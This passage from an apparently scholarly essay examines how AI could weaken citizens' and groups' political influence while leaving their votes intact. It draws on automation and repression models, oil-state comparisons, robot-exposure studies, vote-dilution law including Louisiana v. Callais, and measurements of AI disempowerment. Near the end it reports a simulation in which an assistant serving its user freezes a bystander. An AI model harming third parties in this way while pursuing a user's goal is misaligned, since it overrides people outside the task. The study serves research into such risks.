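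This theory only partly supports the idea that the vote will stop giving people influence once they lose their leverage. It holds that elites extended the vote so that people's gains would outlast a particular moment of unrest. But elites may have respected the vote afterwards because unrest could return. If AI permanently removed that possibility, they would have less reason to respect the vote.

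Other scholars doubt that fear of revolution explains every extension of the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of Britain's nineteenth-century elite favoured a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public services, such as sanitation, instead of on favours for a few. Voting rights extended for this reason did not depend on the threat of revolution, so they might survive if that threat disappeared.

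Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, extend the theory of revolt to automation. In their model, a worker who stays at home keeps her wage, w. Joining a revolt costs her c, and she gains b if it succeeds. She therefore joins if she thinks the probability of success is greater than:

(w + c) ÷ b

Suppose w is 50, c is 10 and b is 100. She joins only if she thinks the revolt has more than a 60 percent chance of success. Automation then cuts her wage, w, to 30 and raises b to 160, because there is more capital income to seize. She now joins if she thinks the chance is above 25 percent.

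A government that represents the owners of capital can respond by slowing automation, by funding public services that workers would lose in a revolt, or by repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while redistribution has to grow as automation spreads. If repression costs 10 percent of output and redistribution rises from 2 percent to 15, the government will at some point switch to repression. Acemoglu and colleagues find that their model economy ends in repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. Letting firms create new tasks for workers doesn't change this result.

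If the threat of revolt is very weak, the government keeps redistributing and has no need for violence, because it has to spend only a little to prevent a revolt. This case is closest to the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which surveillance makes an uprising nearly hopeless.

Real governments have more choice than the model allows, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention examples from three countries. The Mexican state used repression when miners feared that machines would displace them. American authorities facing coal strikes in 1902 and 1943 found new ways to compensate the miners. In Brazil in the 1990s, the response combined repression and compensation.

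### The comparison with oil states

A few governments already need little from their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as evidence that a government that doesn't rely on taxing its citizens can ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Researchers disagree about whether oil has this effect. In 2001, Michael Ross compared countries and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries may have differed from others before anyone found oil. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to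 harm democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that foreign companies had previously controlled.

If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the main AI systems would resemble an oil monarchy. One that taxed private AI companies would depend on those companies, which might gain the leverage that citizens had lost.

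Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Countries such as the United States would also have elections, courts and parties in place before AI reduced the need for labour, so Norway is probably a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia. But every oil state still needs people to staff its army and administration, so none of them shows what would happen if AI did that work too.

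### Robots, unions and votes in Congress

More direct evidence comes from an earlier wave of automation. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) studied whether industrial robots made members of the US Congress less responsive to organised labour between 2004 and 2014. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, publishes a scorecard of how often each legislator votes for its position. Balcázar compared changes in these scores across about 410 congressional districts.

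Districts that adopt many robots may differ from others in ways that also affect politics. Balcázar therefore measured how quickly each industry adopted robots in five European countries, then estimated each district's exposure from its mix of industries in 1970. This method isolates the pressure to automate that came from technical progress abroad.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the scores of members of Congress by about 1.2 percentage points. If the federation based a year's scores on 25 votes, that would be about one changed vote for every three members. The estimate ranges from 0.7 to 1.8 points depending on which local conditions the calculation accounts for, and the lowest figure isn't statistically significant.

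Balcázar attributes the drop to weaker unions. The same increase in robots reduced union membership by about 2.6 percent, or some 700 people. Robots had no measurable effect on public-sector unions, whose members do work harder to automate. The effect on members of Congress disappeared once he accounted for the fall in union membership, but it remained when he accounted for the fall in employment. This suggests workers lost influence mainly because fewer of them belonged to unions, even though they could all still vote.

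Scores could drop because a representative began to ignore unions, or because the district elected a new representative from the other party. Balcázar found no significant effect of robots on the Democratic vote share, which makes the second explanation less likely, though small shifts can still flip close seats.

Robots may also have discouraged people from voting. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots but not in counties more exposed to import competition, although both shocks reduced incomes by similar amounts. Their survey experiment suggests this is because people think the government can do less about automation than about imports. People who think politicians can't help them may give up their influence by not voting.

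Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2024), in *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States*, found a similar pattern in an earlier period. Workers more exposed to computer-controlled machine tools had less confidence in American institutions, and turnout fell in the South.

### Early evidence from AI

The first evidence on AI suggests a different effect. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared how the vote in 2,715 American counties changed between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in this share, about 0.1 percentage points, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points above what it would otherwise have been.

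They offer two explanations. The first is that AI created jobs, and moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for the stronger local economy. The second is that the jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. Because the Democrats were both the party in power and the party of the left, a single election can't fully separate these explanations.

The study measures who won votes, not whether the winners then did what voters wanted. It also covers a period when AI increased demand for workers in the places that adopted it, so it doesn't test what happens when labour is needed less. Antoniades and colleagues expect the pattern to change as AI spreads.

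### When dependence works against voters

People can also lose influence because they depend on a job. In *Firms as Electoral Monopsonies*, Avenancio-León, Barbalau and colleagues (2026) studied employers that dominate a local labour market. In their survey, workers at such firms were more likely to receive political messages from their employer and to report that these messages influenced how they voted.

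This can happen without any pressure. If a town has one large factory, its workers may vote for whatever they think will keep it open. The employer can also shape those expectations on purpose, for instance by warning that a tax increase would lead to job losses. In the model of Avenancio-León and colleagues, workers may then oppose policies they would otherwise support. Using American voting records, the researchers estimate that dominant employers raise Republican turnout, and that weakening these employers' power could have narrowly changed the results of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, both of which were close.

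AI could strengthen employers' control over how workers vote by making jobs scarcer, so that workers have more to fear from losing theirs. If people instead received an income that didn't depend on any employer, they could vote more freely. Kulveit and colleagues treat labour mainly as a source of influence, but it can reduce the influence of a worker who has only one possible employer.

People who lose their jobs may also lose politically useful contact with others. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,200 employed Americans, describes the workplace as an important place to meet people with different political views. Unions also recruit there.

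### Using the vote to limit or tax automation

While elections work, a majority that sees its influence declining can slow automation or take a share of the profits. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) models automation as a political choice of this kind, in which each household's preference depends on how much of its income comes from work and how much from capital.

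Suppose output is 100 per household, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital. Automation would raise output to 110, with 55 going to each. The median household earns an average wage but owns only a fifth of the average amount of capital. Its income would fall from 68 (60 + 8) to 66 (55 + 11), so it votes against automation even though average income would rise. A household with an average wage benefits only if it owns more than a third of the average amount of capital.

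Jacobs and Zamparelli find that if wealth is more concentrated than labour income, a democracy chooses less automation than free competition would produce. If political power depends on wealth instead, there may be too much automation. Greater concentration of wealth widens the difference in automation between the two systems, because the typical voter then owns less capital and the owner of the typical dollar is richer. If most people owned a good deal of capital, a democracy would have less reason to limit automation.

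Blocking automation wastes the extra output, which voters could share by taxing it. In the example, a 30 percent tax on capital income, with the proceeds divided equally, changes the median household's choice:

| Tax on capital income | Median household's income without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 66 |
| 30 percent | 77.6 | 79.2 |

The household prefers automation at any tax rate above about 17 percent. If automation raised output only to 102, still split evenly, the tax rate would have to exceed 77 percent.

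In Roy and Saha's models, which Acemoglu and colleagues summarise, workers with different skills vote on both automation and redistribution. In the 2025 version, they choose either maximum automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it, depending on how productive automation is and how skills are distributed. In the 2026 version, displaced workers move to a less advanced part of the economy and push down wages there, so the people already working there oppose automation too. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* also assumes majority voting, and finds that workers do best in the long run by taxing capital more heavily than labour to fund a partial basic income.

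In practice, a falling labour share doesn't automatically lead voters to raise taxes on capital. Labour's share of American income fell between 2000 and 2018, yet in 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent. This doesn't refute the models, because voters choose between parties on many issues at once.

### Whether the vote can stand alone

These voting models assume that the majority's choice takes effect. In practice, officials have to collect the tax, courts have to uphold it, and the owners of capital have to comply. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension of their model. The extension begins with a democracy, whose decisions cost the owners of capital more as capital accumulates, until the owners support a coup.

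Several things could keep the vote effective even if workers lost their leverage. AI companies compete and need courts to settle disputes, so many owners would have reasons to preserve the legal order. A coup also needs people to carry it out, at least until machines can replace soldiers and officials. Retired people are a somewhat encouraging precedent, since they can't strike but politicians still compete for their votes. However, they live in states that depend on millions of working citizens who expect to retire themselves.

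Redistribution could also weaken citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if most people live on government payments, the government gains economic leverage over them. It could then influence votes as a dominant employer does, by leading people to expect that their income depends on the result. A payment fixed by law and owed to everyone would be harder to use this way than one officials could withhold from individuals. Giving people shares in AI companies would spread the risk further, though a government that no longer feared its citizens could also confiscate the shares.

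Citizens can most easily secure such protections while the government still needs their work, which is also when the protections seem least urgent. Mohseni's argument for getting commitments early applies to citizens as much as to unions.

### Resistance and reversals

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of influence leave out the people who would fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss but neglect feedback that would slow it, and that they give too little weight to conflict and collective action.

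Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that people's expectations of advanced AI bring about. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, whatever its finances were. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise long before it could. The strikes over AI clauses in 2026 were a small example, since some of the workers walked out before any system could replace them.

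His criticism weakens the claim that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues do explain why resistance might fail. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Governments may also repress workers who resist, which is the usual response in *Automation and Repression*. Resistance has better prospects early on, because people can still withhold work that others need.

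### Evidence that would separate these views

The views differ on what will happen as governments rely less on taxing wages. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, policy should follow public opinion less closely in the countries where this reliance falls most, even if turnout and election rules stay the same. If the vote alone is enough to preserve citizens' influence, policy should follow public opinion as closely as before, and taxes on capital should rise where most voters want them to. Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that spending on repression will eventually replace redistribution. Jedlička's account would gain support if public opposition repeatedly stopped or reversed the use of AI.

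Rising incomes wouldn't show whether citizens keep their influence, because incomes would be expected to rise under relative disempowerment too. The most informative cases will be those in which a majority wants a measure that would be costly to the owners of AI, such as a new tax or a limit on replacing staff. Researchers could record whether legislators adopt the measure, whether officials enforce it, and whether it survives the next change of government.

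Researchers could also repeat Balcázar's study with AI in place of robots. Following the same legislators over time would show whether they change their votes as their districts adopt AI, or whether different people win the seats. Comparing districts where AI has increased demand for labour with districts where it has reduced demand would test whether citizens' influence depends on their labour being needed.

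## When a loss of influence is a harm

People who grow richer while their votes matter less may not feel harmed, and some may be glad of the trade. The argument that AI can harm a group without touching its vote or veto has three premises:

1. An event harms a group if it leaves the group's interests worse served than at the relevant baseline.
2. Losing influence can do this, because the group can then expect worse outcomes or because having less influence is itself a setback.
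3. Deploying AI can cause a harmful loss of this kind while the group keeps its vote or veto.

If all three are true, AI can harm a group while leaving its formal rights intact. The bargaining example shows that AI could cause such a loss of influence. The workers could still refuse any offer, but their pay fell from 60 to 30 once the employer could replace strikers.

The idea of a group's interests is harder to defend, because members disagree. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. A poll, an assembly and an AI summary might therefore produce different accounts of the same workforce's aims. But a pay cut that makes nearly every worker poorer harms them, whatever the workforce would say collectively. When a change helps some members and hurts others, one has to report who gained and who lost instead of giving a single verdict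 on the group.

A group that loses influence can end up with better or worse outcomes. On the seven-seat council, the workforce bloc gets its way about 94 percent of the time if the other four members vote by independent coin flips. If all four instead follow one AI adviser, the bloc gets its way only when the adviser agrees with it, so it does worse unless they agree at least 94 percent of the time. But if each of the four had previously voted against the bloc nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the bloc would have gotten its way on only 34 percent of votes. An adviser that sided with it half the time would then improve its results, even though the bloc's votes could no longer change any outcome.

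### Four baselines

Whether a group is worse off also depends on what we compare its position with. Suppose a regional council has two large parties of equal size and a small party from the hill villages, where 15 percent of the region's people live. When the large parties disagree, the hill party decides. It has used this power to get 30 kilometres of village road repaired each year, out of 100 in the whole region.

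Both large parties then start following the same AI planning system. They now agree on almost every project and no longer need the hill party, which keeps all its seats and votes. The villages get 22 kilometres of repairs a year. The cost of repairs has risen by half, but the AI system finds enough savings for the council to keep repairing 100 kilometres. Without it, the council could have afforded only 67, and the hill party would have secured its usual 30 percent, or 20 kilometres.

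Dividing repairs by need would give the villages 25 kilometres, because they have a quarter of the region's worst roads. If every resident had equal influence and repairs followed influence exactly, the villages would get 15 kilometres.

| Baseline | Village roads repaired per year | The villages, with 22 km, are |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 30 km | worse off |
| Today, without the AI system | 20 km | better off |
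| A fair division, if fairness means need | 25 km | worse off |
| Equal influence for every resident | 15 km | better off |

Comparison with the past is the easiest because the council has records of it. Mohseni similarly asks whether people would do worse under a bargain with AI systems than they did before AI. In this example, however, comparing with the past means attributing the rising cost of repairs to the AI system.

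Asking what would have happened without the system separates its effect from other changes. But nobody can observe the 20 kilometres, and the council and the villages may each prefer an estimate that suits them. This baseline also gives odd results when someone else would have done the same thing. If a rival company would have sold the council an equally good system a day later, the villages would have lost their influence anyway, and neither company would seem to have made any difference. In such cases it makes more sense to compare a council that uses AI planning with one that doesn't, whoever the supplier is.

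A fair division is harder to identify. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether to divide repairs by need, population or taxes paid. Judged by need, the villages suffer an injustice that the AI system didn't remove. Saying that the system harmed them is less accurate, because it got them 2 kilometres more than they would otherwise have had.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished setting back someone's interests from wronging them. A thief who has to return a stolen bicycle suffers a setback but isn't wronged. The best way to test whether the AI system set back the villages' interests is to compare their situation with what it would have been without the system. Standards of fairness and equality help decide whether the villages have a justified complaint. So far they have lost no road repairs because of the system, so it has harmed them only if their loss of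 influence matters in some other way.

### Groups that seem to have lost nothing

The villagers might prefer 22 kilometres without influence to 20 with it. Whole populations would face the same choice under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The preference is reasonable if the arrangement will last, but influence protects the villagers if it doesn't. Suppose there is some chance each year that the system's priorities will change and leave them with only 10 kilometres. With their old influence, they could prevent this and always get 20. Without it, they gain on average only if that chance is below one in six. If it is one in four, they can expect 19 kilometres a year, so they have already suffered an expected loss even while they receive 22.

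In a 1980 article, Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. One reason for a group to want power, even if it reliably gets its way through luck, is that it may change its mind. If the villagers decided they needed a bus service more than road repairs, a decisive party could demand one, while a party that was merely lucky would keep getting road repairs. Luck's dependence on other people is a weaker reason to prefer influence, because influence depends on them too. The hill party was decisive only while the large parties disagreed.

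Sometimes a group loses influence because others have gained a fair share. The villages had 15 percent of the population but received 30 percent of the repairs, so people elsewhere might welcome the change. If AI helps tenants write objections as good as their landlord's, the landlord loses an advantage but is not wronged.

This doesn't justify every loss, because a group can lose influence without other voters gaining any. All three voters in the earlier example became less likely to be decisive when they moved from majority rule to unanimity. If members of the two large parties follow the planning system without question, they also give up influence. The villages' lost influence then passes to whoever sets the system's priorities, and other residents have no more say than before. Anyone who defends a group's loss as a correction should be able to show who gained.

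A group that accepted the new terms may still have a complaint. The office staff in the veto example accepted 9 only because the employer's chatbot had made refusal worse, and they never agreed to the chatbot itself. Acceptance is better evidence that a group has no complaint if the group understood the terms and could have refused without losing what it had. Even then, members who were outvoted may have a complaint.

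Political scientists call people's willingness to accept decisions that go against them "losers' consent." This willingness keeps a democracy stable, and Fulay and colleagues note that it depends heavily on whether people think the process was fair. But an unfair process can seem fair, so losers' consent doesn't settle whether a group has a valid complaint.

### Whether political equality requires equal influence

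If everyone has a right to equal influence, a group with less than its share has a complaint even if its outcomes are good. Ronald Dworkin rejected such a right in a 1987 article on political equality. He distinguished impact, the difference a person can make with her own vote or choice, from influence, which also includes what she can achieve by persuading others. He supported equal votes but thought that equal influence would require restraining people who are unusually persuasive or devote their lives to politics. He argued that when a very rich person has more influence than others, the real objection is to the unfair distribution of wealth.

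Thomas Christiano gives equality a larger role. He argues that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. In his view, giving everyone an equal say lets them all see that society treats them as equals. By an equal say he means equal resources for taking part, such as votes and information, and he doesn't require everyone to be equally successful at persuasion. He is also concerned about persistent minorities, groups that lose almost every vote.

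Niko Kolodny doubts that people have much reason to want influence for its own sake, since a single vote rarely changes the result of a large election. He thinks people can object to being subordinate to others who have more say. Deciding a question by lottery would leave everyone without influence, but it wouldn't make anyone subordinate.

These accounts differ on whether workers have a complaint when only their employer can afford a skilled AI delegate. For Christiano, the workers do, because they lack equal resources, even if the pay deal turns out well. Kolodny's account supports a complaint if the employer gains greater control over decisions that bind the workers. Dworkin's reasoning would support one only if the employer's greater wealth were itself unfair.

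None of the three would object simply because a group became less likely to be decisive after its neighbours heard a good argument. Equal influence, meaning an equal chance of being decisive, is too demanding a baseline, because any successful argument can change those chances. Equal access to the means of influence is easier to defend. It would let the hill villages question the AI planning system, submit evidence to it and see its priorities on the same terms as the large parties.

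### Vote dilution in American law

American courts have spent decades deciding when citizens who can still vote have lost something the law protects. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court considered Alabama's state senate, where some districts had about 41 times as many people as others but elected the same number of senators. The Court held that diluting a vote could deny the right to vote as effectively as banning it, and required districts to have roughly equal populations.

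A group can lack influence even when its members' votes carry equal weight. *Allen v. State Board of Elections* (1969) dealt partly with a Mississippi law that allowed counties to elect their supervisors by a countywide vote instead of by district. Black voters who formed a majority in one district could then lose to a white majority across the county. The Court held that such changes needed federal approval under the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

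Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in 1982 to cover rules that result in less opportunity for minority voters. *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) then set out how to prove vote dilution. As the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains, the minority had to be large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, and its members had to vote cohesively. The white majority also had to vote together enough to usually defeat the minority's candidates. A court then considered all the circumstances to decide whether the political process was equally open.

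These conditions concern how people actually vote, so they can reveal a loss of effective influence that the voting rules don't show. The workforce on the seven-seat council could make a similar case if the other four members always followed one adviser. The workforce's three members vote together, the other four would outvote them whenever the two sides disagreed, and the three would win more often if the four had separate advisers.

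The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law on 29 April 2026 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had drawn one Black-majority district among its six congressional districts. After a federal judge found that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act probably required a second, the state drew one, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. The Court struck it down by six votes to three.

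Justice Alito's majority opinion rests on a choice of baseline. He reasoned that a voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else lives in the district, which in turn depends on the criteria the state uses to draw its map. Those criteria may include protecting incumbents or helping one party. On his reading, Section 2 entitles a minority voter to "nothing less and nothing more" than the chance such criteria would give anyone else.

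Challengers now need evidence that supports a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. They must also offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that achieves the state's political goals. When they show that racial groups vote differently, they must rule out party loyalty as the explanation.

The majority argued that the Fifteenth Amendment, which Section 2 enforces, bans only intentional discrimination. It also pointed out that federal courts can't hear complaints about maps drawn for partisan advantage. Where voters' race closely matches the party they support, a party could present a partisan complaint as a racial one.

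Justice Kagan's dissent begins with a hypothetical state with six districts. One is a circular county in the middle that is 90 percent Black, and the other five are 90 percent White. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and White residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and adds each to a mostly White district. Black residents "can still go to the polls and cast a ballot", but they can no longer elect anyone they prefer.

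If the six districts have equal populations, each new one is about 23 percent Black. The legislature could say it wanted six Republican seats instead of five. While voting stays so polarised, no map with a majority-Black district can produce six Republican seats, so a challenge would probably fail under the majority's test.

The opinions differ on how much Section 2 protects beyond the formal right to vote. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, would have limited it to access to the ballot and the counting of votes. Under the majority's reading, it also protects minority voters from districts drawn to disadvantage them because of race. Justice Kagan compares minority voters' ability to elect candidates with that of the state's White voters.

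The majority's baseline isolates the effect of racial intent, much as the comparison with a council that had no AI system isolates the effect of AI. The weakness of the majority's baseline is that the state chooses the other criteria, and a party that expects few Black votes may want the same district lines as someone acting from racial prejudice. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* also objects that the text of Section 2 covers unequal results as well as intentional discrimination. Kagan's baseline detects the loss whatever the legislature's motive, but using it to protect minority voters can require a state to take race into account, which the majority considers unconstitutional in most cases.

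The decision soon affected other voting rights cases. In Mississippi, it undid a victory by Black voters that should have led to special elections for the state's supreme court, as Bedillion reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (2026). In August, a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider a similar victory in Georgia, according to Rice's *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia* (2026).

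Six Southern states also redrew their congressional districts. WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Republicans failed to make their expected gains in four of those states in the November elections, and that high Black turnout reduced the decision's immediate effect. Travis Crum, the law professor whose analysis it describes, cautions that nobody knows whether this turnout will last.

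Kagan's example shows why turnout matters. If Black voters make up 23 percent of the electorate and all support one candidate, that candidate needs about 35 percent of the White vote to win. If Black turnout were 50 percent higher than White turnout, 27 percent would be enough. Dividing the circle eliminates Black voters' safe seat, but they could decide the outcome in several districts if White voters were less united.

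Some protection remains outside Section 2. Ten states have their own voting rights laws, according to Milks's *The Supreme Court Just Changed the Rules on Redistricting*. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also set standards that don't depend on race, such as a requirement that independent commissions draw the districts.

### What dilution law leaves out

Even before *Callais*, Section 2 applied only to rules and practices of state and local governments, and it protected only racial and language minorities. Suppose an AI campaign persuades previously divided White voters to support the same party. Black voters in the district might lose as much influence as they would from a new map, but Section 2 wouldn't cover the loss because a private campaign isn't an election rule. A union, a farming region or the minority faction on a company's board can't bring a Section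 2 claim.

The *Gingles* test also excludes groups too small to form a majority in a district. Such a group may still decide close contests, like the 50 voters who joined an electorate of 1,000. It can lose that influence when other voters' opinions shift, but it never had a majority district for a court to restore.

Dilution law also offers little protection if elected representatives lose their powers after the election. *Presley v. Etowah County Commission* (1992) concerned an Alabama county that had recently elected its first Black commissioner in modern times. Each commissioner had controlled road spending in their own district, but the commission then pooled the money and controlled it jointly. The Supreme Court held that this change didn't concern voting, so it needed no federal approval under the Voting Rights Act. A council that handed its budget decisions to an AI system could weaken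 a minority's representatives in a similar way.

### Studies of disempowerment by AI

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems reduce people's control, though not yet for groups of voters. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one person, the user, while a bystander shares the same space. The user and the bystander each try to reach targets on a grid of 25 squares, and the assistant can move boxes that block their way. The researchers measured the bystander's control by how strongly its actions affected the situation three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less control than it would with an assistant that acted at random.

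Four kinds of assistant were tested on 100 random layouts each, with two kinds of training. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost control ranged from 27 to 96 percent.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's control | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 percent | 49 percent |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56 percent | 61 percent |
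| Move any box | 31 percent | 58 percent |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 percent | 96 percent |

The highest figure comes from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. An assistant trained instead to increase the user's control already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. The assistant's objective therefore mattered at least as much as its abilities, and the bystander could lose control even though nobody had designed the assistant to harm it.

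Whether something counts as a loss also depends on the baseline. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves the bystander trapped. The study counts this as a loss because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, although the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all.

The researchers also trained an assistant to increase both people's control. In 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's control. It made no significant difference in the rest. But protecting the bystander left the user worse off.

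These percentages show how often control fell across the layouts, but not how much it fell. They don't measure harm to a voting group. The bystander acts alone and doesn't adapt, whereas voters can organise, find allies or turn out in larger numbers. Control over one's own movements also differs from influence over a decision that binds everyone. For example, a workforce could have many more options in its daily work and still lose every vote on staffing.

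In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause such effects. Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

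This definition "concerns outcomes, not capacities", and the outcomes are what happens to a person's beliefs, judgments and actions. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment, and the comment misrepresents her position. The paper counts her as disempowered even though she was still able to write an accurate comment herself. The hill villages, by contrast, know what they want and vote for it, but they have lost the capacity to change the result.

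The definition can therefore miss a loss of influence, and it can also classify people as disempowered when they still have influence. A well-informed voter whose side always loses by 20 points isn't situationally disempowered, although her vote changes nothing. A voter misled by a chatbot may be disempowered and still cast the deciding vote, and that influence could let her harm her own interests.

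Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users' approval is therefore weak evidence that they have lost nothing. The same is true of a group's acceptance of terms when it had little choice about them.

Because of privacy limits, the researchers could examine only single conversations, which can't show what happens to a group. An AI system could give thousands of voters slightly slanted advice without any one conversation looking severe. In a close contest, that advice could change the result and leave the group on the losing side with less influence than before.
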